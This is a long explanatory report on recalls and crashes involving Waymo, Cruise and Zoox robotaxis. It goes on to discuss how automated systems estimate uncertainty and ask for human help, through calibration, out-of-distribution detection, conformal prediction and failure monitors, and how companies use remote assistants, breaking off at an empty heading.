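Waymo also says that its cars do better around school buses than people do. Human drivers do often pass stopped buses illegally. The company cites more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) counts five other vehicles that passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January. But those 10,000 violations can't be compared with Waymo's two dozen without knowing how many stopped buses each group met. Waymo says only that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week across the country.

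That figure also shows that stopped school buses are not rare for the fleet. At least in the cases the recall describes, the rare part was the software's prediction that the stopped bus would soon need the road.

### Freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and into active roadworks.

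Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day. It decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars and filed the recall on 17 June. The amended version, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two causes: some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The new software was meant to correct both, and to slow the car whenever it detected a possible work zone. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and let remote assistants do more if a car entered one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

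A passenger's account shows why slowing down mattered. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade said his robotaxi sped up in a work zone in May, with signs and lights around it and police in the distance. He thought he and his fiancée were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

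The cars failed again after the repair. On 5 November, three entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, often so that someone can clear debris or an accident ahead. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one in California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because an officer swerving with lights on probably didn't want to be overtaken.

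On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problems. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other cities the same day, but continued tests there with a trained person behind the wheel. Waymo said that its cars' encounters with construction zones had caused no collisions or injuries.

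Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November and described them as "standard steps" in refining its technology. One is for driving in closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a brash article on a car-news site, says the filing lists eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it announced the recall.

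The other recall followed a crash on 8 May and concerns people directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from its cameras, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. A human driver who briefly loses sight of an officer normally remembers the instruction, but the software apparently treated it as lapsed. Waymo finished installing an update for this on 6 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports the company's general reply that its cars outperform comparable human benchmarks and greatly reduce injury crashes. That reply is about average performance, which even a successful repair of this fault would hardly change.

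Freeway roadworks are common, but driving datasets contain few examples of them. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost of the instrumented vehicles that record driving, which limits how many places researchers and companies cover. A company can add recordings of closures after each failure, but cones, barrels and signs can be arranged in many ways. Waymo's experience between June and November suggests that its first batch of improvements covered too few of these arrangements.

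### Flooded streets

Flooding led to the simplest of the recalls. On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed".

Waymo narrowed its operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars may drive, the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude more places and weather conditions in which a car might encounter a flooded high-speed road. These limits were an interim measure. Waymo filed a recall for 3,791 cars on 6 May, and NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement that the company still had to describe the final remedy.

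The limits may also have been too narrow at first. CBS News reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. Waymo responded, in Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), that the San Antonio incident had injured nobody and had prompted it to review similar situations.

In San Antonio, the car detected the flood, just as other cars had detected the school buses and begun to stop for them. In each case the software then chose the wrong action. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle but not for deep water, and a driver who couldn't judge the depth would have good reason to stop. Better object recognition therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent these failures. The software also needs the right priorities when two ordinary aims, such as making progress and keeping out of danger, conflict.

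### Collisions with people

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported that the child's injuries were minor.

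Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports Waymo's claims that the car detected the child at once and braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. In its own statement, Waymo used a model of human reactions to estimate that such a driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

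This is plausible as a claim about braking. NHTSA is also investigating whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared, given the school and the time of day. The starting speed matters a great deal here. A car that brakes with a steady deceleration $a$ over a distance $d$ slows from $v_0$ to

$$v = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2ad}.$$

If the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, then $2ad = 17^2 - 6^2 = 253$. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at $\sqrt{253} \approx 15.9$ mph would have stopped just short of the child. This rough calculation suggests that driving one or two miles per hour slower could have prevented the collision. A person with slower reactions might also have avoided it by slowing down in advance for the double-parked cars. Waymo's comparison leaves this out if its human driver was also going 17 mph.

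On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked, ran into her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact, although the woman was under the car. The software was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

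Pulling over is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it caused serious injury. The engineering firm Exponent studied the crash for a January 2024 report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found that one of the car's cameras had recorded the woman's legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. It judged that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

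Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after such a collision. In its filing, Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver by then, so they could easily have covered that distance without revealing the fault. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

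Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a milder version of the same problem. By its own account, on 8 May 2025 in San Francisco, one of its empty cars braked at a junction and a person on an electric scooter ran into it and fell beside it. The car then started moving again and completed its turn. It didn't touch the rider again, but Zoox recalled 270 vehicles to stop them from moving after a collision when someone might be that close. Earlier that month it had recalled the same number over a crash in Las Vegas. Its software had predicted that a car approaching from the side would pull out, but the car stopped and the robotaxi couldn't brake in time to avoid it.

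### How a safe fleet can fail at easy things

A fleet can be much safer than people on average because most injuries come from common situations. Crashes with other vehicles at intersections are the largest group in Waymo's comparison. Human drivers would have had about 404 such crashes with injuries, and Waymo's cars had 15. That difference accounts for nearly half of the total reduction in injury crashes. A car has a large advantage at an ordinary intersection when its sensors face in every direction and it has no human driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone.

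Failures in a rare situation hardly change the overall injury crash rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet meets a confusing work zone once every 100,000 miles and drives into one in ten of them, while human drivers enter one in a thousand. The fleet is a hundred times worse than people at work zones, but it enters only one per million miles. If one entry in 20 injures somebody, this adds 0.05 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's measured advantage is 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, about 60 times as large.

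The statistics count injuries and airbag deployments, so they leave out many of the failures. Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus behaviour in its recall or from the closed-lane events. It adds that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, and a car that tracks every nearby child as it passes is less dangerous than a driver who never noticed the bus. Still, two dozen harmless passes are weak evidence, since by the rule of three they are compatible with an injury in as many as one pass in eight.

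People handle unusual situations better partly because they bring knowledge from outside driving. Hogan could interpret a traffic break because he knew what police officers do. The same knowledge would tell most people that a child who has just crossed in front of a bus may have friends behind, or that a worker may be standing beyond the cones. People are much worse at paying attention for hours, which is what ordinary driving mostly requires. People and robotaxis therefore differ in how they fail as well as how often, so a regulator has reason to look at both the average safety record and the particular failures. California's order in effect does this by barring Waymo from freeways but letting it operate on surface streets, where the evidence in its favour is strongest.

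### When every car makes the same mistake

Cars that run the same software tend to respond in the same way to the same scene. According to the recall filings, five Waymo cars drove into closed freeway sections in Phoenix on one day, seven did so in the Bay Area on another, and three entered the Burlingame closure. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, so a tired driver may go through a closure while the next one sees the cones and moves over.

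Suppose that $N = 100$ vehicles reach a badly marked closure in one night, and that each has a chance of $p = 0.01$ of driving in. On average one vehicle goes in, whether the drivers are people or copies of one program. The spread around that average is very different. The standard deviation of the number of vehicles that go in is

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)} \approx 1 \quad \text{for independent drivers, and} \quad N\sqrt{p(1-p)} \approx 10 \quad \text{for identical ones.}$$

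With independent drivers, the chance that ten or more go in is less than one in a million. With perfectly identical cars, there is a 99 per cent chance that none does and a 1 per cent chance that all hundred do. A road crew can plan for a single stray car, for instance by parking a heavy truck behind the cones, but a stream of them is much harder to plan for.

Robotaxis in the same fleet don't always make the same mistake. They arrive at different moments and in different lanes, so their cameras record slightly different scenes, and one may stop where another drives on. Human errors are also partly linked. A missing sign can mislead everyone, and drivers copy one another, which may be why one car followed the Waymo car past the Austin school bus. But a fleet's mistakes are linked much more closely, and they can appear overnight. Waymo's August 2025 software release made its cars worse at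 handling school buses, and no ordinary event would do that to 3,000 human drivers in the same month.

This link also makes a single incident stronger evidence about the other cars. One person driving into floodwater is weak evidence about other drivers, but when an empty Waymo car did so in San Antonio, it was good evidence about all 3,791 cars in the recall, and the company restricted all of them that day. A company can also correct a whole fleet at once. Waymo installed its school-bus fix in every affected car within 12 days, while retraining all of Austin's drivers that quickly would be impossible.

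Stopping every car at once causes its own problems, as happened when a power cut in San Francisco left robotaxis standing in the streets. Fast updates can also give every car the same flaws. Waymo's June software reached every driverless car in the freeway recall within two weeks, so by November they all had the same gaps in how they handled a closed lane.

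## Can a system tell when it needs help?

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, rejected the Legionnaires' bacterium as unrecognised but gave no sign that its cholera advice was incomplete. A remote assistant who waits for a robot to call can likewise help only with the gaps that the robot detects.

A system that refers cases to a person when it needs help must therefore compute a number that rises when its answer is likely to be wrong. If the number gets high enough, the system abstains, which means it hands the case to a person instead of deciding it.

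### Noisy inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a warehouse camera records a grey shape in bad light that could be a person or a coat on a rack. More training pictures won't help, because this picture doesn't contain enough information to tell which it is. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Now suppose the camera records, in perfect light, a new model of forklift that resembles nothing in the training data. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and should shrink with more data.

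*JUCAL* (2026) explains that even someone who knew the true pattern perfectly would still face aleatoric uncertainty, although an additional measurement can reduce it. For example, a heat sensor would distinguish the person from the coat. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar line between ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. It also treats cases where the type of model is too simple to fit the true pattern as ambiguity, and more data won't fix those either.

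The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is not sharp. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss is random only until someone measures the coin's physical state well enough to predict it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories are too few and that researchers use them inconsistently. The distinction is still useful here because a method that detects bad light may be unable to detect a new forklift.

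### When asking is worth the cost

Let $p$ be the probability that the machine's answer is wrong, $C_e$ the cost of an error and $C_r$ the cost of asking a person. Deciding alone has an expected cost of $pC_e$. Asking costs $C_r$, if the person is always right. The machine should therefore hand the case over when

$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a penalty for asking that is a fifth of the penalty for an error. A machine with two possible answers should then decide only if one of them has more than an 80 per cent chance of being correct. It should decide at both 88 and 96 per cent, so it doesn't need an exact probability, only the correct side of the threshold. The penalty for asking can also vary from case to case, and is higher on a freeway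 than in a car park, for example. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) covers this more general version.

People make mistakes too. If the helper is wrong with probability $q$, asking costs $C_r + qC_e$, and the rule becomes

$$p - q > \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

Take a parcel-sorting robot for which a misrouted parcel costs \$20 and a question costs \$1, so that the threshold is 5 per cent. (All the figures are invented.)

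| Label | Machine's error rate | Helper's error rate | Cost of deciding | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1% | 1% | \$0.20 | \$1.20 |
| Smudged | 12% | 2% | \$2.40 | \$1.40 |
| Half torn off | 40% | 38% | \$8.00 | \$8.60 |

Asking pays only for the smudged label. The torn one is where the machine does worst, but the helper can hardly read it either. What matters is how much better the person is on that particular case, and inputs that are hard for software are often hard for people looking at the same camera picture. (A sensible warehouse would put the torn parcel aside, an option the formula leaves out.)

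In practice, nobody knows $p$. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, and that later researchers found his rule did poorly when the estimates were badly off.

### Calibration

The obvious estimate of $p$ is the network's confidence. This works if the network is calibrated, meaning that it is right in 90 per cent of the cases where its confidence is 90 per cent, and likewise at every other level. If the sorting robot assigns 98 per cent confidence to smudged labels but gets 12 per cent of them wrong, its estimated error of 2 per cent is below the threshold, so the robot never requests human help with them.

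Engineers can check calibration by grouping test cases by confidence and counting the errors in each group, then rescale the scores to match the observed accuracy. But the correction applies to the mix of cases they tested, and networks often assign high confidence to inputs far from their training data. Calibration is also an average, so a network can be right on 98 per cent of the labels it scores at 98 per cent and still misread every handwritten one, if handwriting makes up 2 per cent of that group.

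A robot arm's raw confidence is a poor predictor of whether it will fail. *SAFE* (2025) tested whether the probabilities that two vision-language-action models assigned to their own movements could separate failed runs from successful ones. On unfamiliar tasks, four versions of this measure had average AUCs between 0.54 and 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is designed to measure directly how unfamiliar an input is. Many reuse a trained network. Some flag an input if the network's confidence is low, and others flag it if its features (the internal numbers the network computes from the input) are far from those of the training examples.

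Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measure tests whether an input is unfamiliar. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two. An aeroplane may score strongly on a feature typical of dogs, and the network will then confidently label it a dog. Li, Lu and colleagues also trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a standard distance measure had an AUC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The road worker's stop sign may cause the same trouble, since learning to tell signs apart does little to make a network record whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

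Low confidence is also common on ordinary inputs, such as a photograph of two objects the network can name. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that let through 95 per cent of ordinary images. On average, the confidence-based detectors also let through more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images.

Engineers can add examples of "anything else" to the training data, but this helps mainly with things that resemble the examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters or mice. Training a different network to give low confidence to a large set of unusual images improved detection on most of their tests, but cut its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 per cent, which makes the method a poor choice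 for a robot that mostly needs to keep working when the light changes.

### Disagreement among models

Several networks trained on the same data should agree where the data determine the answer, but may disagree elsewhere. Training many large networks is expensive, so Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead created four variants of the robot-control model π0.5 by adding small random changes to some of its weights. They measured how much the movements proposed by all five versions differed. The robot carried out only the original's movements.

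In one group of simulated tasks with moved objects, disagreement among the five versions separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.96, but in another group the AUC was only 0.64. Running the unaltered model five times with different random noise gave 0.94 and 0.48. This second method mostly measures how much the model's plausible movements vary, and they can vary widely when there are several good ways to grasp a cup. The 0.64 is probably low because all five versions inherited the same tendency to reach for the object's old position, in which case they would agree and all be wrong.

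Li and colleagues object more generally that as ordinary training data accumulate, the models that fit them become more alike, so disagreement shrinks on all inputs, including those that are still unfamiliar. In their experiment with a simple classifier, more data made this kind of detector worse.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee even if the network's confidence is inaccurate. It produces a set of possible answers, and the robot asks for help if the set contains more than one.

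An engineer first collects $N$ calibration cases with known correct answers. If $f(x,y)$ is the network's confidence in answer $y$ for input $x$, each case gets the score

$$s_i = 1 - f(x_i, y_i),$$

which is high when the network gave the correct answer little confidence. The engineer chooses a tolerable miss rate $\epsilon$, sorts the scores, and takes the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, counting from the lowest, as the cut-off $\hat q$. In a new case, the set contains every answer $y$ with $1 - f(x,y) \le \hat q$. The guarantee is

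$$P(\text{correct answer is in the set}) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

With 99 calibration cases and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If the new case is drawn in the same way as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked together, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new case in among the old ones would not change the probability of the whole collection. An edge case can break this assumption. If a hospital buys a new kind of trolley after engineers have calibrated its delivery robot, scenes with that trolley are not exchangeable with the earlier ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Rare cases that do satisfy the assumption still get little protection, because the guarantee is an average over all cases. With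 an allowed error rate of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the method could miss every case of a kind that occurs once in 10,000 and stay well within that limit.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early robot system based on this method. A language model plans the robot's actions. Suppose the robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The model writes up to four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and assigns a confidence to each. Conformal prediction, typically with 400 calibration examples, then discards the unlikely options. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several.

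Ren and colleagues had a physical robot arm sort toy food in 50 trials, following preferences that its instructions only partly revealed. With a target of 75 per cent, the arm completed 74 per cent of the tasks, compared with 38 per cent without help. It asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of trials. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent, a mobile robot chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time and asked for help in 67 per cent of trials. A simpler way of choosing the set needed help in 81 per cent of trials to do equally well. Requests were frequent partly because Ren and colleagues had built ambiguity into the tasks.

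With a weaker language model, the robot asked more questions but did not make more errors, which is the method's main attraction. But the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen, the robot completed 76 per cent of tasks, because the arm sometimes failed to carry out a good plan. Ren and colleagues also assume that the scene description is correct and that the person always answers correctly. If the vision software labels the metal bowl as plastic, the planner has no basis for ruling it out. KnowNo is therefore much better suited to ambiguous instructions, which a person can quickly clarify, than to objects that the vision software has mislabelled.

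### Detecting failure in robot policies

Later methods monitor the robot as it moves and try to predict whether the attempt will fail. Failure is a better target for prediction than unfamiliarity, since a good policy succeeds in many unfamiliar scenes.

*SAFE* trains a small network on recordings of successful and failed runs to detect failures from the internal numbers of a vision-language-action model. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold. On simulated tasks absent from its training, the detector's average AUC was 0.78, far better than raw confidence, and it added less than a millisecond to each step. In one run, the robot arm missed its grasp and made the placing motion without the object, and the detector raised an alarm.

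Failures can be dangerous to collect, so Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, used only successful runs to build their detector, FIPER. It raises an alarm when the camera images have looked unfamiliar for several steps and the policy's proposed movements have also been scattered. Across five tasks, two of them on real robots, its most sensitive setting caught 91 per cent of failures but also raised alarms in 35 per cent of successful runs. It detected failures on average about 30 per cent of the way through the time allowed. A stricter setting caught 72 per cent of failures, with false alarms in 16 per cent of successful runs. When either signal alone could trigger an alarm, FIPER caught nearly every failure but also flagged 95 per cent of successful runs.

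Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms in familiar conditions, except at the detector's most sensitive setting. They don't prove one for missed failures, because that would require examples of failure. A "statistically guaranteed" detector may therefore have a guarantee for only one of the two errors, so it helps to check which.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the *SAFE* detector on a real robot arm under conditions that differed from those used for calibration, including new objects, clutter, different lighting and new tasks. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. With the π0 policy, *SAFE* averaged 0.41 over a range of thresholds. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. Adding deliberately altered scenes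 and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54, still below the constant alarm. With another policy, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the constant alarm's 0.77. They acknowledge that the extra data don't restore the conformal guarantee, and that a disturbance unlike any they added may still cause the detector to fail.

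### The false-alarm problem

Failures are about as common as successes in many of these tests but should be rare in a deployed system, so even a good detector's results would look very different there.

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of novel cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones, and that one case in 10,000 is novel. A million cases then contain 100 novel ones, of which it catches 95. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 ordinary cases, or 9,999. The number of false alarms for each true one is

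$$\frac{0.01 \times 999{,}900}{0.95 \times 100} \approx 105.$$

More than 99 per cent of the alarms are false, and the detector still misses five novel cases. In tests by Li and colleagues, confidence-based detectors flagged 5 per cent of ordinary images and caught fewer than 40 per cent of unfamiliar ones. At that accuracy, there would be at least 1,250 false alarms for each true one.

The alarms may still be worth answering. If every novel case would lead to an error, then under Chow's rule the system should ask for help whenever an error is more than about 106 times as bad as a request. An error is easily that bad when a robotaxi might hit somebody, but not when a \$20 parcel is at stake. Even for the robotaxi, somebody has to answer about 10,000 requests per million cases and stay alert for the 95 that come from novel cases.

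Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms. If two detectors like this one made independent mistakes, both would flag only one ordinary case in 10,000 and would still catch about 90 per cent of the novel ones, or roughly one false alarm for each real one. Real detectors that use the same image are not independent, because an odd shadow can set off both. Adding up scores over a short window, instead of reacting to a single moment, also helps. Römer and colleagues found that this greatly reduced false alarms and delayed detection only a little.

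### Independent monitors and safe stops

Engineers can avoid the question of what the software has recognised by checking physical quantities instead. A runtime monitor is a separate, usually simple program that watches a few measurements while the machine runs and intervenes if one passes a limit. On a robot arm it might watch force and speed. On a car it might require the clear distance ahead to be at least

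$$d = v t + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before braking and $a$ the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is about 16 metres at 25 mph and 85 metres at 65 mph. The monitor doesn't need to identify the obstacle, so a pedestrian with a disco ball is no harder for it than one without.

A monitor needs measurements that don't share the main system's faults. A monitor that gets its distances from the same network as the planner will miss whatever the network misses. Boeing's redesigned MCAS has a better monitor, a simple comparison between sensors.

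When an automated system passes a limit, it usually brings the machine to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. Stopping is usually right on a warehouse floor, but it can be dangerous elsewhere. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a car that stops in a freeway lane at night may be hit from behind. Stopping on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station is worse than continuing. If a robot arm has pinned someone's hand, freezing keeps the hand pinned, and cutting the power may make the arm drop whatever it is holding.

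So the machine has to choose a safe state that suits the situation, which takes the same understanding whose failure made a safe state necessary. Cruise's robotaxi dragged the woman in San Francisco because its software had misjudged the collision and chose to pull over. The machine also has to stop early enough. At 25 mph a car covers 11 metres every second, so a person who takes ten seconds to answer can't help with a hazard 50 metres ahead unless the car is already braking.

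### Which failures pass silently

The methods are most useful when a problem changes something the machine measures. A smudged label lowers a calibrated confidence score, the presence of two bowls leaves two options in KnowNo's set, a dropped object can change a robot policy's internal values, and a faulty sensor gives different readings from its duplicate.

Many of the worst failures described in earlier sections left no such trace, or left one that the software handled badly. Waymo's car in San Antonio had detected the flood, so a better detector would not have helped. A monitor of distances and speeds would not have flagged the cars that passed school buses without coming close to anyone. Robodebt's program had no confidence score, and its averaging could not detect that a person had worked for only half the year.

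Errors from learned shortcuts are the hardest to catch because the network treats the case as familiar. A robot arm that fetches alphabet soup instead of tomato sauce, as some did in the LIBERO-Plus tests, can move smoothly, grip the tin firmly and put it down in the right place. Its force readings are normal, its proposed movements agree with one another, and the scene closely resembles its training data. The mistake is found only if someone compares the tin with the order.

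## How do remote assistants help robots, and where does this break down?

When a robotaxi detects that it needs help, it sends a question to a person who may be thousands of miles away. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how often these remote assistants help, where they work and how the companies train them. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all replied with detailed descriptions of the job, although each company chose what to leave out. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares Aurora's assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

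### One request from start to finish

Motional's letter gives the example of a car that meets unusual traffic controls in a pickup area. The car stops and sends a remote assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant can see through the car's outside cameras and sensors, but not into the cabin. They can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if the way is clear. If the problem can't be solved remotely, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

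When a Waymo car requests help, the request goes to a free assistant who is certified for that type of request. The car doesn't always stop while it waits, and it keeps making its own driving decisions. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes seconds on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before one arrives. The assistant then returns to a pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car. Some requests are to check whether the car is clean, while others are for a path around an obstacle. In one case Waymo filmed, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

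### Advice and remote driving

Waymo, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox say their remote assistants do not drive the vehicles. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph, so that a car in a bad position doesn't have to wait for someone to move it in person. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. An assistant can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had used this tool only in training.

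The distinction matters because a remote driver always sees a slightly old picture. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 3.4 metres at 25 mph and 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph. The same delay matters very little to an assistant choosing a path for a stopped car.

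Advising a vehicle may not carry less responsibility than driving it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares a request for help to phoning a friend, but Koopman's example of an assistant who misreads a red light suggests that the answer can matter much more than this comparison implies.

### What the companies disclosed

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars, although some cars are always parked or charging. About half the assistants work in the Philippines. A specialist team based entirely in the United States deals with collisions and emergency services.

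The table combines the letters with later answers that the companies gave to Markey's staff.

| Company | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Where assistants work | Training and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | Courses, shadowing and assisted practice; 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 | Michigan | Several days of classes, then simulator and supervised work; shifts under 8 hours |
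| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Nevada | About 60 days |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | Length not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | Classroom and driving; about 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | A test for each type of request, repeated every six months; 9-hour shifts |
| Zoox | At worst 333 | United States | Follows California's rules; length not given |

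Markey's office criticises the wide range of delays and Waymo's use of overseas assistants, who hold Philippine rather than American driving licences. The licences are a reasonable concern because road rules differ between countries. The delays matter less when assistants are giving advice, because a person needs seconds to look at a scene and answer. The total time from question to answer would be more informative, but the only average in the seven letters is Waymo's "matter of seconds".

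All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help. Waymo and May Mobility also treated incidents involving remote assistance as confidential, while Motional said it had had none. Motional also said that unusual stationary obstacles now account for about 6 per cent of its remote interactions, down from about 90 per cent in 2022. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting round obstacles, but it doesn't show whether they get help less often overall.

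The best public figures on how often driverless cars get remote help are old. In November 2023 Cruise told CNBC that its cars started a remote session every four to five miles and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, said the cars were getting help 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week in early 2026. Each hour, that came to roughly 340 miles per assistant on duty. At Cruise's rate of requests per mile, each assistant would get a new request about every 45 seconds. Waymo's rate is probably lower, since the company says its requests per mile have fallen materially, but outsiders can't verify this.

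### Four things that have to go right

Koopman argues that remote assistance makes a robotaxi safe only if the car requests help when it needs it, the assistant understands the scene and has enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem, and the assistant's answer is right.

His list helps explain failures in which help was available. But he goes too far when he adds that every robotaxi incident in the news comes from a failure of one of these items, since no assistant could have answered in time to help the child in Santa Monica.

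A remote assistant may need more than a live picture to understand a scene. If someone is lying in the road, the assistant may need to know whether the car hit them or they tripped. If the car is in an empty street full of machinery, the assistant may need to know that it passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. Koopman therefore thinks that assistants may have to replay what happened before the call, and that understanding a complex situation could take tens of seconds or longer. A service designed to answer within seconds is better suited to narrow questions.

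The need for time and control is clearest in emergencies. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) argues that this exposed the limits of remote supervision when a vehicle or the public needs urgent help. Firefighters in San Francisco can phone Waymo and ask it to move a stalled car. But in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a fire department official complains that crews can't always get through and that the remote operator sometimes can't move the car.

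### The wrong answer in Austin

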